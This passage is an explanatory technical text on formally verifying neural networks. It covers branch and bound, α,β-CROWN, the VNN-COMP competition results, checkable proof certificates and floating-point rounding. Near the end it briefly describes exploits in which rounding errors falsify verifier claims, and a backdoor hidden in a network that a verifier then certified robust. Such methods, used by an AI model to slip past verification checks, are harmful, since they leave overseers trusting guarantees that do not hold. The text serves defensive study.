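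That saving is tiny here, but it grows quickly with the number of ReLUs. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general procedure. The verifier keeps a queue of cases, which at first contains only the original problem. It takes a case from the queue and computes a bound. If the bound settles the case, the verifier drops it. Otherwise, it splits the case in two on a ReLU and adds both halves to the queue. The property is proved when the queue is empty. For five image classifiers, the paper reports search trees of 163 to 2,535 cases, whereas fifty unstable ReLUs have about 10^15 on–off patterns.

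Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because the splitting has to stop. At worst, each case fixes the sign of every ReLU's input, and linear programming then either proves the limit for that case or finds a counterexample. This assumes exact arithmetic and a linear program that includes the sign conditions as constraints. Without those constraints, the bound would cover the whole box and could reach its maximum at an input outside the case.

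Verifiers can also split the inputs. If x1 is between 0.5 and 1, for example, z1 and z2 lie between −0.5 and 2, so the line becomes 0.8(z + 0.5) and y ≤ 0.8(2x1 + 1) ≤ 2.4. The same calculation gives upper bounds of 1.8 for x1 between 0 and 0.5, and about 1.33 for x1 between −1 and 0. The bounds for these three boxes also prove the claim.

But input splitting can't prove every true claim about a ReLU network. For example, it can't prove the stronger claim that y ≤ 2, which the three sign cases have already established. However finely the verifier cuts the square, one box contains the corner x1 = x2 = 1. In that box, z2 can still have either sign, so the line adds a small positive amount to a value that is already 2. The bound approaches 2 as the boxes shrink but never reaches it. Input splitting is also impractical for images, which have thousands of inputs. PyRAT, a verifier from the French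 research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small networks and ReLUs on larger ones.

### Better slopes, multipliers and cuts

A tighter bound settles a case sooner. Each split can double the remaining work, so slightly tighter bounds near the top of the tree can save a lot of computation. α,β-CROWN, which won the annual competition in both 2025 and 2026, is named after two ways of tightening the bounds.

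The α is the slope of the line below a ReLU. For an unstable ReLU, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below ReLU(z), so the verifier has a choice. Using the same slope for both ReLUs in the toy network gives a lower limit on the output:

y ≥ αz1 + αz2 = 2αx1.

On the whole square, α = 0 gives the exact bound y ≥ 0, while α = 1 gives only y ≥ −2. On the strip where x1 is at least 0.5, α = 1 gives the exact bound y ≥ 1, while α = 0 gives only y ≥ 0. Since no fixed slope is best everywhere, α-CROWN, the part of the tool that handles slopes, adjusts them step by step to improve the bound. Every slope in the range gives a valid bound, so stopping early may leave the bound looser, but it will still be valid.

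A bound can get worse after a split if the search settles on poorer slopes for the new case. Ren and colleagues found that this is rare in α,β-CROWN. On their five networks, the bound got no worse in 96.6% to 99.9% of the steps from a case to one of its halves. They therefore skip levels of the tree by fixing several ReLUs at once, and go back if they overshoot. This reduced average running time by 17% to 30% on 500 problems.

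The β brings in the condition that defines a case. To see it at work, let x2 run from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1, and take the case x1 + x2 ≤ 0, where y = ReLU(x1 − x2). Looking only at the box, x1 − x2 could be as large as 1. But in this case x1 + x2 is never positive, so subtracting a multiple β ≥ 0 of it can only raise the total:

x1 − x2 ≤ x1 − x2 − β(x1 + x2) = (1 − β)x1 − (1 + β)x2.

On the box, the right-hand side is at most |1 − β|. With β = 1 this is zero, so y = 0 throughout the case. The multiplier turns a condition on the inputs into a term in the formula, so the verifier only has to maximise over an ordinary box. As with slopes, every β ≥ 0 gives a valid limit, but how tight the limit is depends on β.

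With many neurons and many cases, finding good multipliers takes a lot of computation. α,β-CROWN used to apply them mainly to the final output and keep the limits on earlier layers from the first pass. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to tighten the earlier layers as well with less computation. One of them, complete clipping, looks for the best multiplier for each neuron. With one condition, the best β is always either zero or a value that makes some input's coefficient zero, as β = 1 does for x1, so the program only has to sort a list of candidates. With several conditions, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In one comparison, this took 0.0028 seconds per round, while Gurobi, a commercial linear programming solver, took 2.47 seconds even when limited to ten iterations. The bounds were about equally accurate.

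Relaxed clipping shrinks the box itself. If x2 ≥ 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0, then x1 ≤ 0, so the verifier can discard the half of the box with positive x1 and recompute every neuron's limits on the rest. For a network with three hidden layers, Zhou and colleagues report 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for a full new pass. A box has no diagonal sides, so relaxed clipping sometimes removes nothing. On the original square, the condition x1 + x2 ≤ 0 alone rules out a triangle, but the smallest box around the rest is still the full square. Together, the two kinds of clipping cut the number of cases by up to 96% on some problems.

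A cutting plane is an inequality that holds for the real network but rules out some combinations that the separate lines allow. For the toy network, one such inequality is

ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) ≤ x1 + 1.

On the square, none of the four formulas for y (0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2x1) exceeds x1 + 1. This joint limit is 1 lower everywhere than the x1 + 2 that the separate lines gave, and it proves y ≤ 2 without any splitting. But checking it took all four patterns, which is the work a verifier is meant to avoid. Cuts are worth computing in larger networks when one inequality about a few neurons, perhaps learned from a case already settled, applies to thousands of cases elsewhere in the tree.

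### The annual competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP, has compared these tools every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and related problems form a benchmark. In 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, a correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scored zero. The time limits in a benchmark could total at most six hours. The organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost, and the teams chose their tools' settings before the final problems became public.

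The penalty makes one wrong answer cancel fifteen right ones, so a tool that guesses "proved" still gains points on average if it is more than 93.75% sure. That threshold is far from the certainty that the word "proved" suggests.

In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN came first, settling 2,575 problems (1,493 proved and 1,082 refuted). NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, settled 2,437, and PyRAT settled 2,092.

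The 2026 competition ended in Lisbon in July. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the 24 regular benchmarks, or 94% (1,982 proved and 1,182 refuted). The benchmarks had changed, so the rise from 2,575 does not measure a year's progress. A newcomer, Vibecheck, came second with 3,108. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. It combines most of the techniques above, including bound propagation with adjustable slopes and branch and bound on graphics processors.

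Each benchmark contributes at most 100 points to the final score, whether it has 12 problems or 1,080, so the ranking favors tools that do well on many benchmarks. The count of settled problems gives more weight to large benchmarks, and about a third of the winner's 3,164 come from one benchmark of very small sentence classifiers. Many teams also tune their tools for each benchmark, which a certifier with a new network can't do.

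SuperSimple, entered by Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, gives a better idea of what a non-expert could expect. This deliberately basic tool first searches for a counterexample by following the slope of the network's output, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits a problem into cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. Most false properties in the competition were therefore easy to refute, but most true ones required branch and bound. The 27% somewhat understates what bound propagation can do, because the designers of several benchmarks removed problems that CROWN could prove on its own. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 of the 121 properties that the winner proved.

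### Which networks are within reach

The winner's results on seven of the 2026 benchmarks show how little the number of parameters predicts:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
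| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The ACAS Xu problems now have a time limit of 116 seconds each, and three tools settled all 186. α,β-CROWN settled every problem on VGG16, by far the largest network, but there were only 18, with an average limit of 20 minutes. Some of them change only a single pixel, which leaves most ReLUs stable, so the verifier has little to split. The vision transformers have about one two-thousandth as many parameters as VGG16, yet the winning tool failed to settle 77 of their 200 problems.

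Transformers are harder partly because of softmax. A verifier can draw lines above and below its curve and tighten them by splitting a neuron's range, but no finite number of splits makes the bounds exact. Even the small transformers in the benchmark use an easier form of normalisation than standard ones. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales that finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the best of the other tools reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed problems for which they found counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT's result needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it.

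The way a network is written also affects how hard it is to verify. For the Relusplitter benchmark, two researchers rewrote existing networks to compute the same functions with more unstable ReLUs. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks, SuperSimple settled 52 of 120 problems, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120. Conversely, simplifying a network before verification can help a developer get it certified, as long as the simplified version is the one that runs.

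Current language models are far outside this range. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers. The sentence classifiers come closest in subject, since they deal with medical questions and with questions about whether a chatbot is human. But a separate language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only the small network that classifies the list, not the language model. Its guarantee covers a box of such lists, drawn around some automatically generated rewordings of one sentence. Another rewording with the same meaning may fall outside the box.

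### Training a network to be easier to verify

Developers can also train the network to suit the method. If training penalises a network whenever interval arithmetic cannot rule out a wrong answer near a training picture, the weights shift until its rough limits are tight enough to be useful. MTL-IBP combines this penalty with a second one for mistakes on altered pictures that an attack finds. Kaulen used it to train the six image classifiers in the 60,000 robustness checks described earlier. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no allowed change alters the answer.

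| Pictures and largest change per colour value | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels of 255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels of 255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels of 255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels of 255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level of 255 | standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
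| TinyImageNet, 1 level of 255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Ordinary training gives convolutional networks an accuracy of about 95% on CIFAR-10. Protecting against changes of two levels lowers this by around ten percentage points, and protecting against changes of eight levels, which a person can barely see, lowers it by nearly forty. Even if the proof is sound, a guarantee of this kind is of little use for a task on which a 57% success rate is unacceptable.

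The first two rows also show how timeouts can distort a comparison. The wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but more than twice as many timeouts. If the property had been proved in every case that timed out, certified accuracy would be 74.6% for the wide network and 72.6% for the standard one. So the wide network may well be more robust, but a certifier would still have to prefer the standard one, because it has been proved robust in more cases.

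### What to do after a timeout

A timeout means the verifier stopped with cases still open. The property may be true or false, and the time spent is weak evidence of which. Competition limits are also short, often between 20 seconds and a few minutes, because of the six-hour cap, whereas a certifier with one network to approve can run the verifier for days.

Before waiting that long, it makes sense to search harder for a counterexample and try a second verifier. A quick attack that finds no counterexample is weak evidence that the property holds. In SoundnessBench, a benchmark whose designers hid counterexamples from such attacks, SuperSimple found none, PyRAT found 7 and α,β-CROWN found 45. The best tool also varies with the problem. α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of the traffic-sign properties and Vibecheck refuted 22, but Vibecheck settled one more TinyImageNet problem than α,β-CROWN.

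A longer run is attractive because it changes neither the network nor the claim. If the number of open cases is falling, or the worst remaining bound is close to the limit, more time will probably settle them. More time is unlikely to be enough if the number is still growing, because when every case splits in two, running ten times as long reaches only three or four levels deeper.

Reducing the input set tightens every bound. If both inputs of the toy network lie between −r and r, the straight-line bound is 3r, so the claim y ≤ 2.5 needs no splitting for r up to about 0.83. The guarantee loses no coverage if the discarded inputs cannot occur, for instance because a sensor never reports them. Otherwise, the system needs a check that detects them in operation and switches control to a fallback. With input splitting, the verifier's unresolved cases are boxes of inputs, so the certifier can approve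 the verified region and send only the remaining boxes to the fallback.

Proving a weaker property helps when the original limit was stricter than the application requires. The straight-line bound already proves y ≤ 3 on the full square. If the equipment that receives y tolerates values up to 3, that proof is sufficient, but an engineer has to confirm that tolerance from the equipment's requirements. A certifier who relaxes the limit until the verifier succeeds may prove a true statement that is irrelevant to safety.

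Retraining is the most disruptive choice, because it usually lowers accuracy and every property proved for the old network must be proved again. It makes most sense when many properties time out, which suggests that the network has too many unstable ReLUs for any single adjustment to help. If only one or two properties are unresolved, a longer run or a smaller input set will usually take less work.

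## Producing a proof that a simple program can check

A verifier that finishes in time and reports "proved" may still be wrong. In the 2025 competition, three of the seven tools gave incorrect results or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Because the same input can produce slightly different outputs on different hardware, Kaulen and colleagues also scored the results under a second rule, which accepted counterexamples that missed a violation by up to a millionth. Five tools had errors under that rule.

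| Tool | Errors, no tolerance | Errors, tolerance of a millionth |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

Each tool's count of proofs falls by exactly as much as its errors rise, so all 433 extra errors are verdicts of "proved". Some of those proofs may be right, because a near miss is not a violation. In 2026 the organisers stopped counting a proof as wrong because of a near miss, but eight of the thirteen tools still had errors.

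The errors had different causes. SobolBox samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs it finds, and reports "proved" if those outputs stay within the limit. In Ladner and colleagues' report, its developer calls such verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". Agate's developer partly blames a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. Vibecheck had no errors, but this means only that no other tool refuted one of its proofs.

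Proving the verifier correct once and for all would be better than checking each of its proofs, but Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, consider this close to infeasible for a mature verifier such as Marabou, a large program that runs on several platforms and contains many optimisations. Checking each proof is more realistic, provided that the verifier records it in a form that a much simpler program can follow.

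### Adding inequalities until they contradict each other

Once a verifier has fixed the signs of enough ReLU inputs, a set of linear inequalities remains, and the verifier needs to show that no input satisfies them all. A short way to show this is to multiply each inequality by a nonnegative number and add the results. If the variables cancel and leave a false statement, such as 0 ≤ −0.5, the inequalities have no solution, because any solution would also satisfy the sum.

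Farkas' lemma guarantees that this always works. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, suitable multipliers exist. In symbols, with a table of coefficients A and a list of right-hand sides b, the system Ax ≤ b has no solution exactly when some list λ of non-negative numbers satisfies

λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

The proof that the toy network's output y never exceeds 2.5 starts by assuming the opposite, y ≥ 2.5, written as −y ≤ −2.5. Branch and bound left three cases, each with a linear upper limit on y. In each case, the assumption and the limit both get a multiplier of 1, and the remaining inequalities come from the sides of the square.

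| Case | Limit on y | Multipliers for the sides of the square |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | y ≤ ½x1 − ½x2 + 1 | ½ on x1 ≤ 1, ½ on −x2 ≤ 1 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | y ≤ x1 + x2 | 1 on x1 ≤ 1, 1 on x2 ≤ 1 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | y ≤ 2x1 | 2 on x1 ≤ 1 |

In the case x1 + x2 ≤ 0, the left-hand sides add up to 0 and the right-hand sides to −2.5 + 1 + ½ + ½ = −0.5, which gives 0 ≤ −0.5. The other two cases end in the same inequality.

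The checker repeats these additions and does not depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. It must also confirm that the three cases cover the square and that each limit on y is valid. For x1 + x2 ≤ 0, the limit is the straight line above the remaining ReLU, which is valid because x1 − x2 stays between −2 and 2.

A faulty verifier can do little harm here. If it wrote 1 instead of 2 in the last row, an x1 term would not cancel and the checker would reject the certificate. If it tried to certify the false claim that y never exceeds 1.9, the multipliers in the table would give 0 ≤ 0.1, which is true and so not a contradiction. No other multipliers would produce a contradiction either, because y can reach 2.

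### Marabou's proof trees

Marabou splits on the signs of ReLU inputs and uses the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, within each case. In 2022 a team led by Omri Isac extended Marabou to record a proof as it runs. The simplex calculation already produces the multipliers, so Marabou does not have to search for them separately.

Marabou's format treats every intermediate value as a variable with a lower and an upper bound. With z1 and z2 as before for the inputs to the toy network's two ReLUs, and f1 and f2 for their outputs, the network becomes three equations:

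x1 + x2 − z1 = 0

x1 − x2 − z2 = 0

f1 + f2 − y = 0

Here x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, z1 and z2 lie between −2 and 2, and f1 and f2 are at least 0. Marabou is looking for a counterexample, so it requires y to be at least 2.5.

The proof is a tree. At each branching point, Marabou splits on one ReLU. One branch adds z ≥ 0 and f = z, and the other adds z ≤ 0 and f = 0. Each leaf contains a contradiction vector, which is a list of multipliers, one for each equation. The checker processes a leaf in three steps:

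1. It multiplies the equations by the numbers in the vector and adds them, which gives a combination of variables that must equal zero.
2. It computes the largest value this combination could have, using the upper bound of every variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of every variable with a negative one.
3. It accepts the leaf if that largest value is below zero.

The toy network's tree has three leaves:

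- **z1 ≤ 0.** Here f1 = 0. The equation for y is enough on its own, because f1 + f2 − y is at most 0 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.5.
- **z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0.** Here f1 = z1 and f2 = 0. Adding the equations for z1, f1 and y gives x1 + x2 + f2 − y, which is at most 1 + 1 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5.
- **z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0.** Here f1 = z1 and f2 = z2. Adding all five equations gives 2x1 − y, which is at most 2 − 2.5 = −0.5.

The leaf for z1 ≤ 0 uses the bound f2 ≤ 2, which was not among the starting bounds. It comes from a bound-tightening lemma, which says that if z2 is at most 2, its ReLU outputs at most 2. For each lemma, the proof tree records the bound that triggers it, a vector proving that bound, and the new bound. In this example, the vector selects the equation for z2, which gives x1 − x2 ≤ 2. Marabou has eight such rules for ReLUs. The checker confirms the triggering bound with the same arithmetic it uses for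 a leaf, then checks that the new bound follows by one of the eight rules. With this lemma, Marabou does not need to split on z2 when z1 ≤ 0.

The format also tolerates small errors in the multipliers, so a verifier that works in fast, inexact arithmetic can write proofs for a checker that works in exact arithmetic. Suppose rounding turns the multiplier for the z1 equation into 0.999 in the last leaf. The sum becomes

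1.999x1 − 0.001x2 + 0.001z1 − y,

which is at most −0.498. The leftover terms weaken the contradiction slightly, but the leaf still passes. In the table of multipliers above, the same slip would have stopped the variables from cancelling.

### A checker with a verified core

The original checker for these trees is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic. Rounding could turn a slightly positive result negative, and the checker would then accept a bad leaf. Desmartin and colleagues therefore wrote a new version, Imarabou, in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Imarabou calculates with exact numbers of any length. Their proofs about the checker are also written in Imandra, so they apply directly to the code that runs.

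They proved three things about it:

- If the checker accepts a leaf, the equations and bounds at that leaf have no solution.
- The two branches of a split cover every possibility.
- Each of the eight bound-tightening rules is valid.

The proof about leaves needs only the easy half of Farkas' lemma, which says that suitable multipliers rule out a solution. The converse matters to the verifier because it guarantees that there is a proof to write, but a checker without it would at worst reject good proofs.

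Desmartin and colleagues have not yet combined these results into a proof that the network has no counterexample whenever the checker accepts a whole tree. The existing proofs would not rule out, for example, a programming mistake in how the checker passes bounds from one level of the tree to the next. The checker also receives the equations and starting bounds as input, so the translation from the network file into equations is part of the trusted base.

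Exact arithmetic and simple code made Imarabou much slower than the C++ checker. Desmartin and colleagues tested both on 90 true properties of a network that steers a small wheeled robot. On average, Marabou took about 0.92 seconds to find a proof, and the C++ checker took 0.05 seconds to check it. Imarabou took 106 seconds, about 2,100 times as long as the C++ checker and over a hundred times as long as Marabou took to find the proof. Certificates are useful even when checking them saves no time, because their purpose is to shorten the list of things to trust.

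*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of an earlier version of the checker on ACAS Xu proofs. That version was about 150 times slower than the C++ program and finished every proof in under 40 minutes. Much of the slowdown probably comes from storing data in plain lists, which make theorems about the code easier to prove but waste time on the many zeros in a network's equations. The 2023 version could use a faster structure that skips zeros, although the verification work concentrated on the plain lists.

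That version also had an option to accept some parts of a proof without checking them. When the checker accepts a proof, a certifier should ask which options were on, because if it skipped any lemma, Marabou is part of the trusted base again.

### Why the proofs get so large

Checking a single leaf takes little memory or time. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and five outputs, so a contradiction vector has about 305 numbers, or 2.4 kilobytes in the usual 64-bit format. The check takes roughly one multiplication for each of the network's 13,000 weights, which is about 13 millionths of a second on a computer that does a billion multiplications per second.

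The number of leaves is the problem, because every further level of splitting can double it:

| Levels of splitting, all branches full | Leaves | Size of the vectors | Time to check, at a billion multiplications per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.5 megabytes | 0.01 seconds |
| 20 | 1 million | 2.6 gigabytes | 14 seconds |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 2.6 terabytes | 4 hours |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 2.7 petabytes | 5 months |

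These estimates leave out the lemmas, which add to the size. If exact checking were 2,100 times slower here too, the tree with 30 levels would take most of a year. Real trees are rarely full, since good bounds close many branches early, but a certifier can't count on that for a hard property.

A better proof format could shorten many proofs, but probably not all of them. Searching for a counterexample is NP-hard, so if every true property had a short certificate that a computer could check quickly, every unsolvable instance of a problem in NP would also have a short, quickly checkable proof that it has no solution. Most complexity theorists expect this to be false, for much the same reasons that they expect P ≠ NP.

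*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* removes the bounds that Marabou stores but never uses. On the toy network, Marabou would learn both f1 ≤ 2 and f2 ≤ 2, though none of the three leaves above uses the bound on f1. The method works backwards from the contradictions, keeps only the lemmas they depend on, and then looks for dependencies it can remove while preserving each contradiction. The best version reduced proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, but made the verification run 7% to 20% longer. This is worthwhile if someone will check the proof more than once or store it for years. But even an 82% reduction offsets only about two and a half levels of splitting, so a proof with 60 full levels is still impractical.

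Abstraction could reduce the number of splits. The verifier replaces the network with a simpler one whose outputs are always at least as bad, for instance by merging neurons that behave alike, and proves the property for the simpler network. Until recently, proof-producing verifiers could not include this step in their proofs. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) divides the certificate into a proof that the simpler network has the property and a proof that it bounds the original. An existing verifier such as Marabou can produce the first proof, and the paper proposes a method for producing the second.

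How much this saves depends on how easy it is to prove that the simple network bounds the original. For example, given the cutting plane y ≤ x1 + 1, the formula x1 + 1 could serve as a simple network with no ReLUs. Proving that it never exceeds 2 takes one line, but proving that it bounds the original required checking all four on–off patterns, so the replacement only moves the work into the proof of the bound. Merging neurons is more promising because a proof can justify each merge separately, without looking at combinations. Elboher and colleagues describe their work as preliminary.

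### Binarized networks

In a binarized network, each weight and neuron output can take only two values. Each neuron counts how many of its inputs match its weights and switches on if the count reaches a threshold. Counting uses only whole numbers, so neither the verifier nor the checker has to deal with rounding. The verification question can be written as a list of logical clauses and given to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy them all. SAT solvers have produced checkable proofs for years.

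The thresholds are hard to translate into clauses. Suppose a neuron switches on when at least 50 of its 100 inputs match. Writing this condition directly takes a separate clause for every group of 51 inputs, requiring at least one match in the group, and there are about 10^29 such groups. Translators avoid this by adding variables, but these can make the search harder and the proof longer.

*Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) keeps each threshold rule whole in both the solver and the proof format, so the checker can confirm a step about a threshold directly. On a set of robustness problems, this method produced fully certified answers for 99% of the queries, compared with 62% for the best earlier method, and was nine times faster than earlier certified approaches. It also produced certified estimates of how many inputs violate a property for 86% of the queries,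 compared with 4% before, and was 218 times faster.

These success rates are far better than any available for ordinary networks attempting comparable tasks, but they require a binarized network. The traffic-sign classifiers in the competition give a rough idea of how much accuracy binarization loses. Two of them combine two-valued weights with at most a few thousand ordinary numbers and classify 95% to 96% of German signs correctly. The one with only two-valued weights classifies 82% correctly, but it also works from smaller pictures, so binarization may not explain the whole difference.

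### Checking an outside solver's bounds in Lean

Marabou's trees suit a verifier built around linear programming. The fastest verifiers use bound propagation instead, so a checker for them has to recompute bounds layer by layer. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents such a checker, built in Lean, a proof assistant for writing definitions, programs and proofs. Lean's kernel, a small part of the software, checks every proof step.

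Putting a neural network into a proof assistant is hard. Daggitt (2026) warned in a talk that just writing the network down may crash the proof assistant, since even small networks can have tens of millions of parameters. A proof also needs a definition of each type of operation the network uses, and PyTorch, the most common software for building networks, has more than 3,500 types.

TorchLean represents a network as a graph of operations, each precisely defined in Lean. It uses the same graph to run the network, compute gradients and check bounds, so a user who builds a model in TorchLean does not have to export it to a separate verifier. An outside solver may propose bounds for every operation in the graph. TorchLean recomputes each bound from the bounds on the operation's inputs and accepts the solver's bound only if it is no tighter than the recomputed one.

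For the toy network, for example, interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 4. The checker would accept a claim of y ≤ 5, which is loose but true. It would reject y ≤ 3.9, which is also true, because that bound does not follow from the intervals.

For tighter bounds, the certificate can include the slopes that α-CROWN chose for the lines below unstable ReLUs. Finding good slopes takes a long search, but the checker only has to confirm that each slope lies between 0 and 1 and repeat the calculation with them. Farkas multipliers likewise take more work to find than to check.

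The certificate can also state that a ReLU is always on or always off, but the checker accepts this only if the interval for the ReLU's input shows it. That rule excludes the three-case proof for the toy network. In the case x1 + x2 ≤ 0, the ReLU with input z1 is off, but the interval for z1 on the whole square is −2 to 2, which doesn't show that. For a network this small, a certifier could instead split the square into smaller boxes, which the checker can handle. George and colleagues describe a full version of α,β-CROWN's branch and bound in Lean as ongoing work.

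They tested the checker on 30 problems about fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits:

| Method | Proved, out of 30 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds in Lean | 0 | 6.1 seconds |
| CROWN in Lean | 6 | 22.6 seconds |
| CROWN with adjusted slopes in Lean | 6 | 14.2 seconds |
| α-CROWN outside Lean, on a processor | 13 | 8.4 seconds |
| α-CROWN outside Lean, on a graphics card | 13 | 7.7 seconds |

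The outside solver proved more than twice as many properties, but its results do not count as checked until Lean has replayed the bounds. For speed, even the six that Lean accepted were run with its built-in floating-point numbers, whose operations happen in compiled code that the kernel cannot examine. So a program written in Lean accepted the bounds, but the kernel did not verify the arithmetic behind them. George and colleagues use "checked" for results like these and reserve "proved" for theorems. A certifier who reads that a result is "Lean-verified" should find out whether it was proved or checked in this sense.

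TorchLean also has its own exact model of 32-bit arithmetic. The kernel can check proofs about this model, but running it is extremely slow. In one experiment, a step in the search for counterexamples to a small controller's stability took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with this model, about 80,000 times as long.

The strength of the guarantee varies between parts of the framework:

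| Part of TorchLean | Status |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Theorem that they enclose the true values, for supported operations |
| CROWN bounds | Theorems for some operations; others use looser bounds or have no theorem |
| Gradients | Theorem, provided that each operation's derivative rule is correct |
| Translation of a model into a graph | Theorem for a simple class of programs that only run the network forwards |
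| Bounds from outside solvers | A Lean program recomputes them |
| Code for graphics cards | Tested or assumed to match the definitions |
| Match between the 32-bit model and real hardware | Assumed |

Linear layers, ReLU, sums and averages have simple interval rules, and the graph format also includes convolution, tanh and softmax. George and colleagues certify properties of small networks: digit classifiers, controllers, and networks trained to satisfy equations from physics. In the simplest example, a classifier with one linear layer gets 349 of 360 test pictures right, and Lean confirms for 318 of them that no small change to the picture alters the answer. Each check takes about 0.03 milliseconds.

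TorchLean can also run small language models, image generators and other recent kinds of network, and it defines their operations precisely. For example, a user can state and check that a language model's attention never uses later words. Letting it do so is a common programming mistake. TorchLean does not provide a useful limit on what a trained language model will output. To cover a new operation fully, someone has to write its definition, its derivative rule, its bound rules, a model of its rounding and a checker for its certificates. A certifier considering TorchLean should therefore start by listing the network's operations and checking which have bounds supported by a theorem.

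## Making sure the proof covers the network that runs

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but the networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of almost every operation. A certificate can therefore be correct, and pass a checker that has no bugs, even though the running network violates the property it certifies. Mistakes in exporting the network or preparing its inputs can have the same effect.

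### How the order of addition changes the result

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216, but only the even ones just above that. So 1 + 2^24 rounds to 2^24, and

(1 + 2^24) − 2^24 = 0, whereas 1 + (2^24 − 2^24) = 1.

In 64-bit arithmetic, both expressions equal 1. A neuron's input is also a sum, and different programs add its terms in different orders. A graphics processor, for example, usually splits a long sum into parts, computes the total of each part in parallel and then adds the totals.

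Rounding can make a program running the toy network exceed the proven bound. For example, the network could output y + 1 − d instead of y, where d = ReLU(1 + 2^24 − 2^24). In exact arithmetic d is 1, so the output is still y and the proof that it never exceeds 2.5 is still valid. But a program that adds from left to right in 32-bit floating point gets d = 0, so it outputs 3 when both inputs are 1.

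Rounding errors are usually much smaller than this. *TAO* (2025) derives a standard limit on them. Each addition multiplies the correct result by 1 + δ, where δ is at most u in size, and u is 2^−24 for 32-bit numbers. For a sum of n terms t1, …, tn, this gives

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u) × (|t1| + … + |tn|).

*TAO* assumes that the program adds the terms one after another, but the limit holds for every order, because no term can go through more than n − 1 additions. For the original toy network, rounding can raise the maximum output from 2 to at most 2.0000003, so the claim y ≤ 2.5 still holds. For 1 + 2^24 − 2^24, the limit on the error is about 4, because the terms are large even though they nearly cancel. Large numbers that cancel are the main danger, and someone who controls the weights can add them deliberately.

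### Early demonstrations

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can make a verifier's claims false even when nobody has tampered with the network. They dimmed a picture until MIPVerify, a complete verifier, could only just prove that small changes would not alter the network's answer. They then took the allowed change that came closest to altering the answer and tried adding random noise of about two ten-millionths until the running network misclassified the picture. The search has to be repeated for each way of computing a layer because each one rounds differently.

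*No Soundness in the Real World* reports that in 2021 Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in the optimisation solver that some complete verifiers rely on. This let them hide a backdoor in a network that a complete verifier then declared robust.

### Networks that behave differently on different machines

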